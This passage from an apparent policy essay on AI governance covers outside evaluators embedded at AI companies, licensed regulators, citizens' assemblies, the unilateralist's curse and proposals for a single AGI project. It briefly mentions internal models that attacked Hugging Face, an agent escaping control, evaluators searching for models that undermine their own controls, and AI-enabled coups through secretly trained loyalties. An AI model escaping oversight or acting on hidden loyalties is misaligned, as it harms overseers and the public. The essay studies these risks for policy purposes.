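Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. It also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices.

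The first results came three weeks later. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

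METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for the central finding.

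Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public August report with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its best estimate in the private version was just under 2, and it thought a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but hid how close that estimate was to 2, much like the coarse range that Sobel and Crawford's expert reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

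Bot Mutiny also lists some awkward details that METR disclosed. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator this careful about its conflicts is probably about as good as the arrangement allows, yet the company could still end a line of inquiry.

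OpenAI has gone less far. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks. OpenAI approves the people, decides on any request for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that are only used internally, which are the models that attacked Hugging Face. However, Transluce takes no payment, can say publicly what it asked for and didn't get, and will send its full findings to the foundation committee that can halt a release.

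Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people work inside OpenAI, looking for models that try to undermine their own alignment or controls. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked good groups but broke the spirit of Altman's promise, and that Goodfire's part, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looks like contract work.

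Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. The delegation model assumes an expert who already knows the right answer, but OpenAI decides how much the expert gets to see.

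Wider access increases the risk of theft, because each outside group gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Making evaluators work on the company's premises and machines reduces this risk, and the companies now do so.

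### Licensed private regulators

Evaluators might have more standing if a government licensed them and made developers use them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a full system of this kind in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would write the detailed rules and check compliance. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

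Private firms are attractive as regulators because they can pay salaries that attract technical experts and can rewrite their rules in weeks. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version in which the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage its model caused. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier.

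Credit rating agencies show how badly expert assessment can go when the experts depend on the companies they assess for income. Banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage securities and could shop around for better ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. A regulator paid by frontier AI companies would have even fewer potential clients than the rating agencies had. If it had five clients of equal size, losing one would cut its income by a fifth.

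Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice when a regulator is too lenient. This works when accidents happen often enough to show which regulators are lenient. Suppose a careful regulator's clients would cause a disaster once in 500 years and a lenient one's once in 50. After five years, the careful regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. The government could instead check the regulators' work directly, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and assign regulators to developers so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. But it would then need its own competent inspectors, and private regulation was partly meant to replace them.

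### Delegating a narrow question

Governments already give specialists great power over interest rates and medicines. In the United Kingdom, the finance minister sets an inflation target of 2% and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. The government can also take the decision back in an emergency. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the failure was obvious, though people still argue about how much of it was the Bank's fault.

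US law allows the FDA to approve a drug only if there is "substantial evidence" that it works, which normally means controlled trials. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after ten of its eleven outside advisers had rejected the main trial as evidence that it worked. Three of them then resigned. The clear standard didn't prevent a decision that most of the advisers thought wrong, but it let outsiders say exactly what was wrong with it.

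In both cases elected politicians chose the aim and left experts to answer a fairly narrow question, much as Christiano recommends. The limit in the delegation model similarly keeps a biased expert useful by ruling out the choices where the bias would do the most damage.

AI has no agreed measure like the inflation rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view and judge the evaluators' work. Anthropic's redactions show how hard it is to publish such evidence in practice. The American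 government has a threshold for its tests, but it is classified, so outsiders can't check how officials apply it.

Experts can settle some narrower questions by inspection or testing. An inspector can establish whether a company monitors all its internal agents, or whether its model weights are properly secured. Testers can measure how many hours a skilled attacker needs to get round a model's safeguards, as the British institute has done. Congress or Parliament could set a minimum number of hours and let a public institute hold back any model that falls short. The minimum might be badly chosen, but outsiders could check whether the institute had applied it. Nobody can yet set a comparable number for loss of control, so experts with the final say on that danger would choose the standard as well as apply it.

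## Can ordinary citizens decide well?

Citizens could choose that standard and leave experts to apply it, as Christiano recommends. But most people have never considered what chance of losing control of an AI system they would accept, and answering an opinion poll doesn't require them to think about it for long. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which may explain much of the 22-point spread. A regulator couldn't learn from these figures how much to slow AI development, or what the public would give up to slow it.

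A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Its supporters want to find out what the public would think if it had the time and the evidence.

### How an assembly works

Organisers usually begin by inviting thousands of people at random, and most of them don't reply. Climate Assembly UK, which six parliamentary committees commissioned in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. The organisers then held a second lottery among the volunteers, weighted so that the 110 members would match the country in age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. Over several weekends the members heard and questioned experts and campaigners, talked in small groups with a trained facilitator and voted on recommendations.

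The second lottery can correct only for traits that the organisers measure. People who answer such letters may have more free time or more faith in politics than people who don't. Climate Assembly UK also matched its members to the public's level of concern about climate change, which dealt with the most obvious bias.

Random selection makes assembly members hard to lobby in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. The main weakness is that all the members hear the same witnesses and read the same briefing. If that evidence is misleading, they will tend to make the same mistake, and a larger assembly won't help. A company that wanted a particular result would do best to influence the choice of witnesses.

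### What deliberation does to people's views

The political scientist James Fishkin has run a related kind of event, the deliberative poll, since 1994. Participants answer the same private questionnaire before and after their discussions, and they don't have to agree on anything.

The best-known example is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, health care, taxes, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same survey questions without attending. Among the Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Each party's supporters also warmed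 towards the other party by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. About a year later, the participants voted differently from the control group.

These are very large changes by the standards of political persuasion. They don't show that the new opinions were better, because there is no set of correct answers on immigration policy to check them against.

In 2006, Esterling, Neblo and Lazer recruited 12 members of Congress to discuss immigration online with randomly drawn groups of their constituents. *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* (2011) reports that the constituents became better informed, mainly because the coming session gave them a reason to follow the subject in their own time. How much they learned was unrelated to their prior knowledge of politics. The public's poor scores on AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to people having no reason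 to study the subject.

A few studies have tested judgement against known answers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual guesses. Discussion within the groups improved accuracy more than the loss of independence reduced it, and the groups stayed independent of one another. An assembly could copy this by keeping its small groups apart until each has reached a view.

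Discussion among like-minded people works less well. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, put 63 people from Colorado into small groups, some from liberal Boulder and the others from conservative Colorado Springs. After talking about climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. The groups had no facilitators, balanced briefings or opponents in the room, so how organisers run a discussion seems to matter a great deal.

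It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied an Australian citizens' jury about a road through a rainforest. They found that the jurors' opinions changed mostly while they were absorbing information, before formal discussion began. The jury had only 12 members, but if the pattern is general, a good briefing provides much of the benefit, and whoever writes it has more influence than the facilitators.

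### Are many ordinary minds better than a few excellent ones?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large, inclusive group will tend to make better decisions than a small group of the ablest people, because its members think about problems in more varied ways. Nobody can predict which problems a government will face, so nobody can choose in advance the few people whose ways of thinking will be useful, but selecting members by lottery preserves the variety.

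Part of this argument rests on a theorem in Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In the theorem's model, each possible solution to a problem has a score, and each solver has a method for moving from one solution to a better one. A solver who gets stuck passes the problem on, and the group stops only when no member can improve the solution.

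Suppose there are four safety plans, scored from 1 to 4. Ann can improve plan 1 or plan 2 to plan 3, but can't see how to get further. Bob can improve plan 1 to plan 2 and plan 3 to plan 4, and Cat can only improve plan 2 to plan 4. The table shows where they finish from each starting point.

| Starting plan | Ann | Bob | Cat | Ann and someone who thinks like Ann | Bob and Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
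| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 | 4 |

Ann is the best individual, but a second Ann adds nothing, while two weaker people with different methods always find the best plan.

Hong and Page prove a general version under four main conditions. All solvers agree on which solutions are better, no solver always finds the best one, one solver is better than all the others, and every solution except the best can be improved by at least one solver. If the pool of candidates is big enough, a sufficiently large random group will then beat an equally large group of the top performers. In their computer simulation, ten random solvers scored 94.5 on average and the ten best scored 92.6.

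In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem's conditions practically assume its conclusion. If some solver can always improve on any solution short of the best, a group that includes every kind of solver can't get stuck. And in a huge pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, though they could repair the theorem by adding a condition. She argued that their simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than of diversity.

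Thompson is right that the theorem gives very little support for real assemblies. It assumes that for any bad plan, somebody in the group can improve on it, but a government would need to know whether that is true of an actual group. The simulation is also fragile. Its solutions have random scores, so knowing one part of the problem doesn't help with the next. When Grim and colleagues made the scores less random in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), expertise became more useful and groups of the best solvers could win.

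The first condition, agreement about which solutions are better, is the hardest to meet for AI. A random group may well contain somebody with a better idea for detecting a deceptive model, but the other members would have to recognise that it was better. They might also understand each other perfectly and still want to accept different levels of risk. The argument works better for noticing who a plan would hurt. A nurse might have asked in April what would happen to hospitals that weren't on Anthropic's list of defenders with early access to Mythos. A panel of security specialists might also have thought to ask, but less reliably.

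### What happened when companies and governments asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants proposed rules on a website and voted on each other's without discussing them, so this was closer to a structured poll than an assembly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that participants agreed on most proposals but split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Anthropic's researchers turned the popular proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of the principles overlapped with the company's own, but the public's list put more weight on impartiality and on being accessible to disabled people.

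The researchers trained one model on each list. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. Asking the public therefore had a modest, measurable benefit, but Anthropic chose the question, filtered the proposals, wrote up the principles and kept the model as an experiment. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it uses for Claude.

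Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public input. Landemore advised that programme and thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach made possible. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in many countries to judge its models' answers, then adopted some of the rule changes their views suggested and rejected others. In 2022 Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions of harassment in virtual reality, and it held two smaller forums on generative AI in the next two years.

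All of these exercises concerned how a product should behave. None of the companies asked the public whether to train a model, release it or pause, and each kept the right to ignore the public's answers.

Taiwan's government gave citizens more influence, though on a narrower problem. In 2024 scammers were using AI-generated videos of celebrities such as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, to sell fake investments. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the website of Audrey Tang, then the country's digital minister, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what to do. Thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked 447 of them to match the population. They met in 44 online rooms, where, according to Tang, participants had to persuade the nine others in their room before an idea could go forward.

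The assembly proposed labelling unsigned adverts as probable scams, making platforms pay for losses from unsolicited deepfakes they had promoted, and slowing down services that refused to comply. About 85% of members agreed, and parliament passed a law with support from several parties. Agreement was probably easier because almost nobody supports scams. Tang organised the process and is the main source for how well it went. Still, the law shows that a legislature can use citizens' advice and keep the final say.

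### Whom does the public want in charge?

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through RAND's American Life Panel and weighted to match the population. When asked how important it was that somebody monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave at least 6 out of 10 and 48% gave 10.

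The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who picked another option, more than half chose a partnership, although 72% of the whole sample had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher.

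People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. In a regression that controlled for age, income, sex and views on American and Chinese leadership, each extra point on the monitoring scale raised the odds of choosing a partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

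Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those respondents may have firmly believed that none of these institutions deserved their trust. The question also combined operating AI systems with overseeing them, which are different jobs, and the list didn't include citizens themselves. So the survey is good evidence that Americans want oversight, but weaker evidence that they want an international body to provide it. Respondents answered more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, and before the government restricted any models.

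### A global assembly to set the pace

Eleven days after Amodei called for pacing, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of both laboratories and governments. Landemore and Tang think companies and countries would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same, which requires verification and a witness that everyone believes. Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but they can't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government, if the laboratory brings them in and they judge it by thresholds it set for itself.

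This is a good diagnosis of the evaluators' problem, and randomly chosen people do have one advantage as witnesses, because they have few if any shares in AI companies, no hope of a contract and no career to protect. But they can't tell from their own knowledge whether a training run has stopped. The assembly would have to rely on experts for that, so its most useful power might be to choose the evaluators and set the thresholds, which would remove both weaknesses that Landemore and Tang identify.

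Speed is an obvious difficulty. The 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate needed seven weekends over about nine months to produce 149 proposals. Amodei forecast in September that a dangerous swarm of agents could arrive in less time than that. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies, argues that they can keep up with the technology because each panel can reconvene very quickly, but organisers would first have to recruit and brief the members. In August Landemore proposed working at three speeds. AI systems would first consult the public through popular chatbots and draft a global constitution for AI within months. Online discussions between people would then correct the draft, and local assemblies followed by a global one would revise it over several years. The fastest stage is also the least trustworthy, since AI companies would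 own the tools that summarised everyone's views. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 frontier models, which found that many held more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed.

Citizens' assemblies are too slow to have dealt with an agent escaping on a Sunday night. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that citizens set the limits within which officials may act in an emergency, and later review whether the officials acted legitimately. Slowness is tolerable in both tasks, though the limits would need regular revision because rules written for this year's models may not suit next year's. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* even counts some delay as a benefit, because a slower decision can gain legitimacy and take safety into account. This argument is persuasive for decisions about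 releasing a model, but much less so for an emergency stop.

Secrecy would be a harder problem to solve. METR's most informative evidence about Anthropic was too sensitive to publish, and the American government's threshold for testing models is classified. A criminal jury can hear some evidence in private, but its members all live under one country's laws. In a global assembly of 1,000 people that mirrored the world's population, about 42 would be American and roughly 170 Chinese. The export controls of June 2026 would have barred nearly all the members from using Fable 5, the model they might have been judging. A few evaluators could see the secret evidence and answer the members' questions about it, but the assembly would then be endorsing facts it could not check.

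Whoever writes the agenda could decide much of the outcome. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the same forum, warns that in most countries the members wouldn't discuss the safety of advanced AI unless somebody raised it. The post compares a premature assembly to one on the climate in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and global warming could wait. Governments might have cited that conclusion for years. But organisers who insist on discussing extinction would also be steering the members. One remedy is to ask an open question, as Tang did by text message in Taiwan. Another is to let members call their own witnesses and return to a subject when the evidence changes.

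The members could decide well and still have no effect. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected three and weakened many others. In early 2021 the convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. Irish assemblies have had more success, partly because voters decide constitutional questions by referendum. In 2018, after an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, 66% of voters agreed to repeal the constitutional ban. In 2024, however, voters heavily rejected two amendments that came out of another assembly's work, after the government had changed the wording. Voters outside the assembly hadn't heard its arguments and had no duty to defer to its members.

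A global assembly wouldn't have a parliament or an electorate to act on its advice. Landemore compares the force of a global AI constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades although no court enforces it. Countries that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. That threat might persuade a small country to join, but the United States already has the leading laboratories and controls much of the supply of advanced chips. Its government also seems unlikely to join voluntarily. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the country opposes "anything to control" the technology.

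National citizens' assemblies look more promising for now, because a legislature could give them a specific task. Congress or Parliament could ask a few hundred citizens to recommend the highest acceptable risk from releasing an AI system, require the regulator to apply that limit unless legislators voted to change it, and call a new assembly every year. Foreigners who bear the same risk would have no say.

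## Should one body decide, or many?

A national assembly can set the acceptable risk only for its own country's developers. If Britain's limit is 1 in 10,000 and another country's is 1 in 100, a company in the second country can still release a system that British regulators would refuse, so everybody is exposed to the risk allowed by the loosest limit. A single body with authority over all developers would solve that problem, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes or stop it from abusing its power.

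### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting, reportedly remarking that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin's rabbits to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take an action alone, the action happens if the most optimistic of them approves. Harmful actions therefore happen too often, even if everyone means well and is as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it.

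In their model, each of N actors estimates an action's value with some independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if the action's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor gets it wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead rises to about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten.

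In the jury theorem, a larger group can help because a majority vote follows the middle estimate, where errors tend to cancel out. Here the highest estimate decides, and it becomes more exaggerated as the group grows.

Suppose five developers independently judge whether to release a new kind of AI system. Each has a 20% chance of approving a harmful release and an 80% chance of approving a good one.

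| Rule | Harmful release happens | Good release happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer can act | 67% | 99.97% |
| One developer decides for all five | 20% | 80% |
| Majority vote | 5.8% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

Putting one developer in charge is much safer than letting anyone act alone, but a majority vote prevents more harm than either and allows more good releases than a single decider would. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to decide collectively, and only a weak reason to have one decider.

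Requiring unanimity blocks a good release 67% of the time, exactly as often as letting anyone release alone allows a harmful one. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic judge now decides the outcome. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

The figures change a lot if the developers make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time they all reach the same judgement because they rely on the same tests, and the other half they judge independently. The harmful release then happens 44% of the time if anyone can act, 13% under majority voting and 10% under unanimity. The curse is milder than when the developers always judge independently, but requiring unanimity also offers far less protection.

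Real developers also have a financial reason to approve, and if one goes ahead, the rest may follow to keep their customers. The theoretical model fits best when a single release decides the outcome for everyone, as when a company publishes an AI model's weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, which ranked just behind two of Anthropic's models on one performance index, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). If Kimi K3 turned out to be dangerous, it would make no difference how cautious every other developer had been. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models.

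### Lifting the curse

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail if the information is dangerous to share or the actors don't know who the others are. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

An actor can also correct for its own optimism. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most, so they bid less than their estimate. Similarly, a developer should ask what a release would be worth if every other developer had looked at it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate should be before it goes ahead, when the true values are centred on zero and vary as much as the errors. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists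 aren't so cursed* adds that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in every kind of agent.

Developers could do a rough version of this. A company that sees four rivals holding back similar systems has some evidence that those rivals know of a danger, but they may just be fixing bugs.

The third remedy is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means keeping your own opinion but letting the group decide. The group could follow existing law or hold a vote. If a vote is impossible, each actor could imagine how one would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because height has nothing to do with optimism. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. This precedent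 is encouraging, although few of the scientists stood to lose a fortune by waiting. Genentech, which turned the technique into a business, wasn't founded until 1976.

A vote among developers would be biased because it would leave out anyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build. It would also leave out the millions of people whom a release might harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss widening the vote to include them, and excluding any participant who plans to ignore the result. If developers instead follow national law, the country with the most optimistic government decides for everyone.

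*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a case that seems to support it, that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg, and that people may remember lone rebels’ successes better than their failures.

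A leak also differs from a dangerous release in who makes the decision. Ellsberg gave the public information and left it to decide what to do about the war, while a developer that publishes a dangerous model decides for everyone else. A rule against acting alone could therefore bind companies that want to release a system without binding employees who want to report a danger.

### One project or several?

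Some proposals go beyond a shared rule and would merge the leading Western laboratories into a single project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, tentatively oppose a merger because it would concentrate power. They consider its effects on racing and security unclear. A merger would end the race between Western companies but might alarm China into racing harder. A single laboratory would be easier to guard than several, but it would also be a more attractive target for theft.

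Whether to merge AI projects depends on how much a merger would lower the risk of an accident and raise the risk of a seizure of power. As a rough illustration, if each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Merging them into one project with a 2% chance would cut the risk by 7.6 percentage points. If a seizure of power would be as bad as the disaster, the merger is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a seizure by less than 7.6 points. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. People tend to favour one project if they worry mainly about accidents, and several if they worry mainly about dictators.

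In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe how such a seizure might happen. People who wanted to take over a country have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three dangers:

- Leaders could build AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally, instead of to the law or the institution.
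- Somebody could secretly train a loyalty into a system that the army or government later uses.
- A small group could have sole access to abilities such as advanced hacking or strategic planning.

Having several projects protects best against the last danger, because rivals with similar systems could resist. It protects less against secret loyalties, since somebody could plant one at any of the extra developers. It also may not help much if one company is a year ahead of the rest. The paper recommends training systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several bodies access to the most powerful ones.

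Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The project's board would probably have the final say over what its AI systems did. If those systems quickly built much better ones, the project could gain enough of a lead to disarm other countries or stop them from building comparable systems. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long it keeps improving and how much the project depends on outsiders. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government could intervene.

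Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make advanced chips. A coalition that included all the chip suppliers would be harder to restrain from outside, so its members would have to restrain each other.

Forethought still thinks that taking this scenario seriously strengthens the case for a coalition, because if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But it says this alone doesn't settle what would be best overall. It describes a coalition of democratic governments with fixed votes, weighted to give large countries more. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, while a country might gain control under one vote per person by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought acknowledges, however, that fixed votes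 could become very unfair as populations changed.

Forethought offers several reasons for leaving out non-democracies, including evidence from a survey of 24 countries. Across all of them, 64% of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while including all 8 billion adds little more. This argument works only if the increase is measured in multiples. In absolute numbers, the second step adds 7.9 billion people, far more than the first.

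The countries left out would have good reason to steal the technology or attack the project, so Forethought wants them to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. Those assurances may be hard to make credible, since nobody could enforce the project's promises if it became a world government.

The arrangement would be temporary, with a fixed date for renegotiation. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent. Under its 1964 interim agreement, the American member had about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States could block such decisions but couldn't make them alone. Permanent rules replaced the agreement in 1973. Unlike a satellite network, though, an AGI project might be able to overpower its members and refuse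 to renegotiate.

Countries could give one body the power to stop AI while leaving development to several separate projects. This seems much safer than centralising development too, because a body that can only block releases and training runs doesn't have its own powerful AI to seize control with. It still isn't perfectly safe, because if the body blocked every developer except a favourite, it would create the single project that people were trying to avoid.

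### Do rivals need coercion or assurance?

How much power a blocking body needs depends partly on what its members would do if they trusted each other. In the July letter, AI companies' employees observed that anyone who slows down alone is at a competitive disadvantage. Game theorists study two situations that fit this description, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of two rivals, and higher numbers are better.

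| What the two rivals do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| You race, your rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| You slow down, your rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns a government one point more than slowing down, whatever its rival does. The government would race even if it knew its rival would slow down, so better inspections alone wouldn't help. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by adding a penalty of more than one point for racing.

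The stag hunt is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a hare. Here each side prefers to slow down if the other will. If q is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so slowing down is better when q is above two-thirds. Inspections that raised a government's confidence that its rival would slow down from 50% to 70% would therefore change its decision without any threat.

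Trust is harder to establish in a larger group because one unreliable competitor can keep everybody racing. If a company has four rivals and each is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is about 66%.

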